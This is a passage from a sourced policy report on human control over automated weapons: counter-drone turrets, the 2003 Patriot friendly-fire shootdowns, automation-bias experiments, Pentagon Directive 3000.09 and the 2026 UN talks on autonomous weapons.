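Orders have come faster than independent test results. Defense One's *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms* (2025) reported that US Special Operations Command had bought an undisclosed number of the turrets, some for boats. The Marines followed in July 2026 with a $6.2 million prototype contract, and plan to add the turret to a pair of light vehicles that now rely mostly on jamming. Sampson writes that the Army and Navy already use it, though much of the Army's use may still be trials. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* reported plans for a large live-fire test with soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division in October 2026, and no results seem to be public yet. The company itself ran the demonstration in an earlier assessment of a newer version for the Army, according to a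 caption in Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*.

An operator who knows that a friendly drone is due back at noon can prevent a mistake by not pressing the fire button. TechSpot therefore goes too far, for drones over a base, when it argues that the final button press "means little" once software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. The objection is stronger if the turret, the Bullfrog, is aimed at people. The company's footage shows it switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground, and TechSpot saw no sign of software that would keep it from selecting a person. Used that way, the Bullfrog would be a sentry gun, and its operator would need to know much more about the target than an outline can show.

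The US Army is also adding similar software to guns it already owns. In June 2026 it tested automated fire control on its standard remote weapon station, according to *Armaments Center’s new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones* (Kowal, 2026).

### Ukraine's Sky Sentinel

Ukraine has a more urgent need for such guns because Russia sends large numbers of Shahed drones at its cities. The Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun, a radar and software that finds and follows targets. UNITED24 Media, an outlet of the state fundraising platform, said in 2025 that the turret had hit targets five times smaller than a Shahed in field tests. It also said the gun could hit targets flying at up to 800 kilometres an hour and bring down a cruise missile within range.

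These claims came with an appeal for money to build more turrets, and the combat figures are modest. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* relayed a report in May 2025 that a prototype had shot down four Shaheds. In June DroneXL (2025) put the total at six or more, citing a military officer who spoke to Business Insider. Nobody seems to have published how many drones flew past the gun or how many it fired at and missed, so its success rate can't be calculated. The U.S. Army does not sell the turrets, and its *Sky Sentinel* (2026) gives a price of $150,000 each and lists short range and bad weather as weaknesses.

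Accounts of Ukraine's AI turret differ on which steps are automated, and none makes clear whether a soldier has to approve each burst. DroneXL mentions automatic detection, tracking and aiming. C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine unveils AI turret to counter relentless drone strikes* adds engagement, and quotes UNITED24 as saying there is no need for human intervention "such as a soldier manually aiming the turret". That example covers only aiming, and a gun that aims itself may still need a person's consent to fire. Euromaidan Press shortened this to guns that "operate without human intervention", which sounds as if no human is involved in the decision to fire.

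UNITED24 Media also wrote that any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city "automatically becomes a target". Ukraine flies many drones and aircraft of its own, so a person or a rule has to exempt them. Unlike C-RAM rounds, ordinary machine-gun bullets do not self-destruct, so some will land in the city the gun is protecting. Somebody must decide beforehand which directions and angles are safe to fire in, even if the gun then fires by itself.

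### American policy since 2021

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said the military did not yet have "the authority to have a human out of the loop". He added that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement" (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*).

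"At some point" could even describe a captain who switches a naval Phalanx to automatic and so authorises its engagements hours before any of them happen. Pelini seems to have meant something stricter, because he spoke of letting a system "operate within a set of parameters" as a question that policy still had to settle. His statement was probably about counter-drone weapons, since the navy had been using automatic Phalanx guns for four decades.

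Major General Sean Gainey ran Pelini's office at the time. By August 2025 he was a lieutenant general in charge of the Army's missile defence command, and he wanted systems that could identify a threat and "auto-select the right interceptor". "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). Defense One interpreted this as a call for machines trustworthy enough to shoot without involving a human, but he doesn't say that in the quoted remarks. A system that identifies the drone and picks the weapon could still require a person's approval before firing, as Iron Dome does.

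In the newest order, a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force in charge of such defences. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as a reform of slow approvals for buying and fielding weapons, and reports no change in who may authorise fire. But the memo puts pressure on officials to agree to requests, because only a delay or denial leaves a record that someone can hold against them. This could well loosen the limits that people set before a gun is switched on.

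No published order seems to have lifted or confirmed the restriction Pelini described. According to TechSpot's summary, general Pentagon policy is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgement over force. This does not clearly require a person to approve each shot.

### How many drones one person can approve

Pelini expected swarms of hundreds or even thousands of drones, and people usually argue that no operator could approve a shot at each one. There seems to be no public figure, from trials or combat, for how many targets one operator can handle. The largest number of drones in the published turret results is seven, at Fort Irwin, and it is not known whether one person approved the shots at all seven.

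The gun would probably reach its limit before the operator did. A Shahed flies at about 120 miles an hour, or 54 metres a second, and crosses the Bullfrog's 800-metre range in 15 seconds. If each approval takes three seconds, the shortest time Lieutenant O mentioned, an operator could approve five drones while they were in range, and could begin approving targets before they came within range. The turret would probably not hit many more than five, because it has to swing to each one, fire and check the result. C-RAM is also limited by its ammunition, because a full magazine lasts for about five targets at 300 rounds each.

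An operator responsible for several guns has less time for each decision. With four Bullfrogs that could each engage five drones in those 15 seconds, an operator would have to make 20 decisions, one every three-quarters of a second, which is barely enough time to see each target and press a button. Singer reported research in which operators who controlled two drones instead of one performed about 50 per cent worse on average. Flying a drone is harder than approving a shot, so the figure does not apply directly, but it suggests that operators quickly reach the limits of their attention. As with Velez-Green's border guns, the number of operators an army is willing to pay for matters at least as much as the number of attackers.

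Armies could also let people approve targets in groups. In 2019 Bruce Jette, then the US Army's head of acquisition, described this to Breaking Defense while discussing an experimental turret for armoured vehicles. The software might propose five targets, a person would approve the list, and the gun would then fire only at those five. Jette called this having a man "on the loop". If the person has looked at each target, though, it is closer to a human in the loop, because the gun cannot fire at anything that person did not approve.

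The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that with group approval "the algorithm is making the target recognition and firing decisions". That is true if the operator accepts the list without checking it, which is likely when the list is long. Group approval also goes out of date. If the gun spends four seconds on each target, it starts on the fifth target 16 seconds after the operator approved the list. An attack drone will not have changed by then, but the crew of a vehicle, the kind of target Jette's turret was meant to shoot at, could have climbed out and surrendered.

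An enemy may also try to jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Singer noted that jamming is enough to stop a weapon from firing if it needs a distant person's permission, and that officers therefore wanted an exception for weapons that had lost contact. That exception is less necessary for guns that protect a base, because their operators can use a cable, as the Israeli army did on the Gaza fence, or sit in the same vehicle as the gun.

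## Patriot in 2003 and how people supervise automatic air defence

A Patriot battery's two operators also work close to their weapon, at screens in a control station. Patriot fires long-range missiles, but this report covers it alongside the guns because it has the fullest public record of people supervising a weapon that can fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. British and American officials investigated, and a psychologist who had worked on the system for decades later published his own account.

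The public record still has gaps. The British government published only a six-page summary. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also released a summary, but its full report is classified. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that US Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

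### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It appeared to be coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply, and the crew fired.

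The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer classified missiles mainly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

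The crew had little other information. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that it was in a particular firing mode.

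The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly. Bode and Watts add that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit their radar. Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

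The battery may have been in either semi-automatic or automatic mode. The British summary describes the crew deciding to fire and launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley blames both shootings on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference here, because the crew would have had the same symbol to judge and the same minute to decide, whether they were approving the shot or choosing not to stop it.

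Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the accident. That seems too strong, because the British board found that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented both the false classification and the shot. The computer's broad criteria were dangerous because several other safeguards had failed that night.

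### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. They ordered batteries to keep their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so a battery could fire only after somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two batteries near Karbala, south of Baghdad, reported an incoming Iraqi missile. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

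There was no Iraqi missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to interference between radars. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. When the interceptor reached the area and searched for the missile with its own radar seeker, it detected an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

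Central Command's summary says more simply that the batteries misidentified White's aircraft as a missile, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story from NBC News Clone. The two accounts are compatible if the radars created the ghost track while following White. The summary also says soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but doesn't explain how. Hawley thinks the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do.

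The standby rule was meant to add a human check by requiring an order before the missiles could launch. The check failed because a person could give that order intending only to get the missiles ready, and the machine could then fire them. Nobody seems to have made the decision to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, and the timing supports him. White's father, who had spoken to navy officials, said that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after launch. In that time the director would have had to notice that the battery had fired, realise that the track was false and give another order.

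False tracks had also worried other crews. The Register quoted a reporter's account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who ran in on a crew and shouted "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly destroyed them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

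By Hawley's count, Patriot made only 11 engagements, and two of them, nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft. Two wrongful shootings in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, but with so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very rare error can do great harm. The count includes no real anti-radiation missiles, so it seems that every time a crew fired at a target shown as one, the symbol was wrong.

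Ding puts the share at a quarter by including an incident two days after the Tornado incident. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting nobody. Because the battery did not fire, the lower figure better measures Patriot's own shooting.

The Board found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing the IFF, giving aircraft safe corridors for their return, improving the links between air defence units, and giving operators more control.

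The last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because an operator with more control still needs a way to tell a real missile from a false one, and in 2003 a battery could be "very much alone", in the Board's words.

### Watching a machine that seldom needs help

Hawley worked for the US Army Research Laboratory and had first studied Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces the trouble to the origin of the automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a system built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be that high, and in a nuclear war people would accept large risks. Patriot had to work lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

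That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and crews had too little time to handle each engagement themselves. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It then cut operator training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers, assuming that a more automatic system needed less skill.

Hawley thinks the opposite is true. An operator who fires by hand gets constant practice and has to know what is in the sky. Someone who watches a computer do it has little to do for long periods, so their attention fades, they lose track of the wider situation and they get slower at taking over. When the computer makes a mistake, the operator may have only a minute to understand an unusual problem that the designers didn't foresee. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help after the shootings, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes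 of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The figures from Iraq suggest that even this understates the boredom. If about 60 Patriot units were on watch for 30 days and dealt with nine missiles, there was one real engagement for every 200 days a unit spent on watch. A crew could easily go through the whole war without seeing a real target, and so without learning from experience what one looked like.

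Hawley wanted the Army to accept that the system makes mistakes and to let crews learn when to trust it. He thought crews should train on difficult and ambiguous cases instead of repeating drills, and stay in the job long enough to become expert. He also wanted engineers to test designs with real operators while they could still change the designs. He wanted to keep automatic fire, which he thought was necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together.

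Hawley says he warned of all this in a 1992 paper, and that an Army investigator told him it had predicted what happened in Iraq. The Army laboratory published a version only in 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific the original warning was. Hawley also says that researchers like him can predict the kinds of error people will make, but not when or how often.

### The *Vincennes*

The Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong about the Tornado. The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, made almost the opposite mistake. They told their captain that the airliner was descending when their computer correctly showed it climbing, and he approved the shot on that basis.

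The official investigation blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The crew took the aircraft's failure to answer their radio warnings as a sign of hostility, although an airline pilot may not have been listening on those channels. Ding puts more weight on the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To work that out, the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, while fighting Iranian gunboats.

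Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for such an indicator while the contractor, RCA, was developing Aegis in the 1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. The navy's main chance to comment on the written requirements was one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page investigation report on the shootdown mentioned the captain more than 70 times but did not mention RCA.

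The reused track number may also help to explain the mistake, although Ding treats this only as a possibility. If someone queried the airliner's old number, the computer would have correctly returned "descending" for the American aircraft that now had that number and was landing on a carrier.

These explanations are compatible, because people are more likely to fill gaps with what they expect to see when a display is hard to read. One of the senior officers in charge of air defence could still have caught the error by checking the altitude on the system, but did not. The crew had about four minutes in all, compared with one minute for the Patriot crew.

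The mistake was avoidable. The frigate *Sides*, another American warship nearby, received the same radar data over a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft", and his crew identified its civilian transponder code at almost the moment *Vincennes* launched its missiles. Bode and Watts point out that *Sides* did not have Aegis. The aircraft also did not seem to be heading for *Sides*, which must have made it easier for the crew to stay calm.

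### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents are poor evidence of how often people trust machines too much, because nobody investigates the occasions when trust was justified. Experiments can measure this at least roughly. The largest with a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and South Korea.

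Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In the real rounds, they had seven or ten seconds, and the aircraft was partly or wholly obscured. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

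They did so 23 per cent of the time overall, but they may have given way nearly half the time when the adviser disagreed with them. Advice can only change a person's mind if it contradicts their first answer. If the advice was right in half the rounds, as the design implies, it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of them, however good the participant was.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how this varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. With other factors held constant, people with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching when an AI advised them. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more when they know a little about it and to be more careful when they know a lot. If soldiers are similar, a short course on an automatic weapon could do more harm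 than good. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it can't show that training would have this effect.

Participants could also switch answers for reasons other than automation bias. They averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Extensive testing raised the rate of switching to an AI's answer by only about two percentage points. People took advice from a well-tested human slightly more often than from a well-tested AI, so some of the effect is deference to advisers in general.

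Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to think differently from the public. This is doubtful for Patriot crews, who have weeks or months of training and know that a mistake may kill someone. When researchers gave a similar identification task to US Army cadets at West Point, the cadets seemed to judge better when to trust AI than civilians of similar age and education did. However, cadets have not spent months at a radar screen, and their training is broader than an operator's.

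Other differences suggest that the survey may understate the danger. Participants answered before they saw the computer's answer, whereas the Patriot crew saw it first and had no picture of the aircraft to compare it with. Nobody in the survey believed that a missile was coming towards them or had been sitting through an uneventful night shift. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people often defer to a machine on a military task, but its percentages should not be applied to a weapon crew.

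### Whether training and better displays can restore control

According to Hawley, the most important change the Army made after 2003 was to accept that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, taught operators to question the computer's classification, and put cases like those of 2003 into their training. Ding reports that the military also upgraded the software and adjusted the displays.

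The best argument that such measures work comes from *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on doctrine, training and certification. CSET concludes that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, though mishaps remain possible. The British inquiry supports this conclusion, since a crew better trained on false alarms might have waited a little longer, which would probably have saved the Tornado.

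The Navy has also shot down a friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, hit an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely. One accident in a busy campaign does not prove that the Navy's methods fail, but it is a reason not to assume that they reliably prevent friendly fire.

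Ding doubts that even more experienced Patriot operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service, and that the military should have to certify a design before awarding the contract. This is convincing for the altitude display on *Vincennes*, which training could not have changed, but less so for the Tornado. The Army could have loaded the missing code, delivered the radios or taught crews about false alarms without redesigning anything, and narrower criteria would have needed only a software change.

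Fourteen years after the shootings, Hawley judged that the Army had done too little. It had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. During tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when the test departed from the script. These mistakes are the most direct evidence on whether the changes worked, though Hawley gives no figures.

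The strictest measure took the decision to fire away from the crews. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in place. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never really tested. Its advantage is that the Air Force knows where its own aircraft are and does not depend on one battery's screen. But a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, and the batteries had reported a false ballistic missile just before White was shot down.

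## What official rules and proposed treaties ask of these weapons

The US Air Force went well beyond what American policy requires when it barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission. The Pentagon issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It binds only American forces. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that fire by themselves, and in November 2026 a UN conference postponed the question for up to two more years. The general law on war and human rights still applies to these guns, but lawyers disagree about what it requires.

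### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the American delegation told UN experts that no single level suits every situation, and that judgement over force is different from manual control of the weapon. The directive's phrase therefore does not require a human in the loop. A commander who thinks carefully about where and when to switch on an automatic gun may meet the requirement without seeing any of the targets.

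The directive's more concrete provisions require the military to test the weapon under realistic conditions, train its operators and give them controls they can understand. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. Anyone who orders its use must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Patriot crews in 2003 had barely trained for false alarms, and these provisions address what went wrong then more directly than the phrase about judgement does.

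Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clarify the phrase when it rewrote the directive. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, changing the phrase would have been very significant because the United States has built its position at the UN around it.

### What the directive exempts, and the rule on human targets

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* normally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, both before formal development and again before the military fields it. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, unless they select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits this exemption to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and adds an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed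 vehicles and vessels.

The new wording on human targets makes little practical difference, because a crewed aircraft or boat is equipment and people can die under either version. A Department of Defense official called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change". That description is fair for the wording on human targets but less so for the new exemption.

Neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people, but such weapons fall outside the exemption and must go through the senior review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that review if the military need is urgent, but not the separate legal review.

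The Pentagon does not appear to have published any change to the directive in 2025 or 2026. TechSpot still described the policy in the same terms in its July 2026 article on the Bullfrog turret. The Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.

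A Phalanx in automatic mode fits the exemption almost perfectly because it defends a crewed ship against missiles and aircraft and may have only seconds to respond. But the exemption depends on supervision. If a ship left its gun in automatic with the panel unattended, as *Stark*'s panel was in 1987, it would be hard to call the gun supervised. The directive would also have allowed *Jarrett* to have its gun in automatic near a friendly battleship, leaving the captain to decide whether that was wise.

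A sentry gun that fires at a person by itself would need the full review. So would a gun like the Super aEgis II, even if its owner intended to approve every shot, because the 2023 text of the directive exempts a weapon that waits for an operator's approval only if it has no autonomous mode. An American version of South Korea's remote-controlled K-6 would not need the review. The directive allows officials to approve automatic guns that target people, provided the guns go through the full review.

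### How the UN experts define an autonomous weapon

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

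For these guns, the most important part of the report is its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Hours before the group adopted the final report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how he understood the description, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In his reading, it covers weapons based on what they can do, whatever purpose their makers had in mind. A system falls inside the description if people have chosen only a class of targets and the machine picks from it, but outside if people have determined the specific target or a specific group, such as a particular formation.

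Phalanx is clearly covered, since its crew approves anything that passes the gun's tests. The K-6 at a Korean guard post is not covered, because a soldier picks each target. The Super aEgis II in manual mode is harder to place. Its capability is a reason to include it, but its operator determines each target, which is a reason to leave it out. In den Bosch said the two parts should be read together, but did not explain how to treat a gun that has both modes.

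In remarks on this paragraph on 1 September, South Korea and Israel both wanted the description to focus on what people had decided beforehand, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The draft then under discussion would have excluded a weapon only if people had determined both its target and "the moment of engagement". Israel objected that the essential question was who determined the target, and that once people had done so, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human".

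That wording could affect the crowd-control turrets in the West Bank, where a soldier chooses whom to shoot and a computer very probably chooses the exact moment. Under Israel's view, the turret is not autonomous, but it might count as autonomous if people also had to set the moment of firing. Israel's view is reasonable when the target is a missile in flight but less so when it is a person, who may stop being a threat between the soldier's choice and the shot. The requirement that people set the moment of firing may have been dropped, since in den Bosch's explanation three days later covered only who had determined the target.

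Israel also welcomed a reference to "lethal force". Belgium wanted to drop "lethal", warning that the word might exclude less-than-lethal weapons. That could leave out turrets that fire gas and sponge-tipped bullets, although another paragraph covers weapons that are used without killing anyone.

South Korea supported a suggestion from Singapore that people should take account of the "anticipated circumstances" of an attack. Singapore had argued that nobody can fix the exact circumstances in advance, because the weather or the enemy may change them. South Korea was more explicit about control in 2015, when its delegation told an earlier round of CCW talks that it was wary of fully autonomous weapons that remove meaningful human control, because they might malfunction, leave nobody accountable and raise ethical problems. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing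 rules based on existing law, with no general ban on weapons that select their own targets.

Neither country's statements commit it to having a person approve every shot at the Korean border or the Gaza fence. Both armies' known current practices are consistent with the statements, but so would be much more automation.

### Defensive guns and weapons aimed at people

The December 2025 draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which would let states exempt defensive weapons later, but it did not exempt Phalanx, Iron Dome or any other by name. According to Turkey's statement of 4 September, the final version of that paragraph also leaves room for future understandings. Turkey also read another paragraph as still allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person had authorised earlier, including for self-protection. That reading would cover an automatic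 naval gun.

The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", wording close to the Pentagon's. States would achieve this partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They would also make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time, and reduce automation bias. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece accepted this wording because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said for the record that the wording does not require constant, direct control.

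There was no separate ban on weapons aimed at people. One measure in the December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would stop a sentry gun from firing by itself even at an enemy soldier, because a soldier is not an object. But the measure was listed among things states "should" do, and its stated purpose was to protect civilians, so a government could argue it still allowed fire at troops. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained after the September session that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, but it did not list them.

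The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit how they use the rest. Under that approach, states could still use a Phalanx against missiles, within limits, but not an automatic gun at a border fence. In August, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, urged states to return to the idea of a specific ban on weapons aimed at people.

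### What the November conference decided

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. An Irish-led group of 50 states had proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, Russia, the United States and Israel opposed setting a timetable for binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement.

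*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press also reported the softer verb and the lack of any commitment to binding rules, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

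The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement alongside a much less positive news report. The ministry is partly right, because states now have a mandate to draft something by 2028, while earlier mandates covered only a "set of elements". But the draft may not be binding, and any one state can block it.

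As of December 2026, no new treaty obliges South Korea, Israel or the United States to keep a human in the loop. States that want such a rule could negotiate it outside the CCW, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines. None of those three countries joined the mine ban, and they might well stay out of a treaty on these weapons too.

### Automatic fire in a zone closed to civilians

An army might fence off a strip of land, warn everyone to stay out and set a gun to fire at anyone inside. Supporters such as Velez-Green argue that this gun does not need to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because no civilian should be there. Maya Brehm examined this kind of case in *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a Geneva Academy legal study of autonomous weapons that guard borders and other perimeters.

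The rules for opening fire depend largely on whether the shooting is part of hostilities. In an armed conflict, soldiers may fire at enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, unless they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Civilians keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and walking past a warning sign does not count as taking part. Away from hostilities, the role of soldiers guarding a border is closer to that of police officers, and human rights law allows them to shoot to kill only as a last resort, to protect someone from an imminent threat to life.

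Brehm concluded that when a state uses such a weapon for law enforcement, people must stay actively involved in every use of force. In hostilities the law allows more automation, but people must still limit each attack in space and time so that they can notice when circumstances change and respond. Closing a zone gives a commander reason to expect few civilians there, but people must still make these judgements because the closure does not establish who any particular person on the screen is.

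A CCW protocol that South Korea, Israel and the United States have all joined lets armies lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines in areas that they mark, monitor and fence. A mine does not identify anyone, so these states already accept some automatic killing in closed zones. Supporters of automatic fire can cite this precedent, and a gun that recognises raised hands would arguably be an improvement on a mine. But the protocol requires the fence to keep civilians out effectively. Defectors and other civilians have repeatedly crossed the Korean fence, and Israel's Yellow Line in Gaza is a row of painted blocks that the army has moved. About 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines completely.

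The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a closer case in 2001. East Germany had fitted parts of its border fence with devices that sprayed metal fragments when somebody disturbed a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted former leaders over the deaths at the border, and three of them appealed to the European court. It found that mines and automatic-fire devices, with their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", had violated the right to life, as had the orders to border guards to stop crossings at all costs. The ruling does not bind South Korea or Israel, and it concerned unarmed people leaving their own country in peacetime, whereas a Korean gun would face a hostile army.

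These differences matter during an invasion, but much less on an ordinary night under an armistice that has been in force for 73 years, when the person at the fence may be a defector. An automatic gun would then have to determine whether that person was threatening someone's life at that moment, and no published test shows that a sentry gun can do this. Brehm therefore has a much stronger case in peacetime than the argument for a closed zone, which becomes plausible only once large-scale fighting has begun.

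### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

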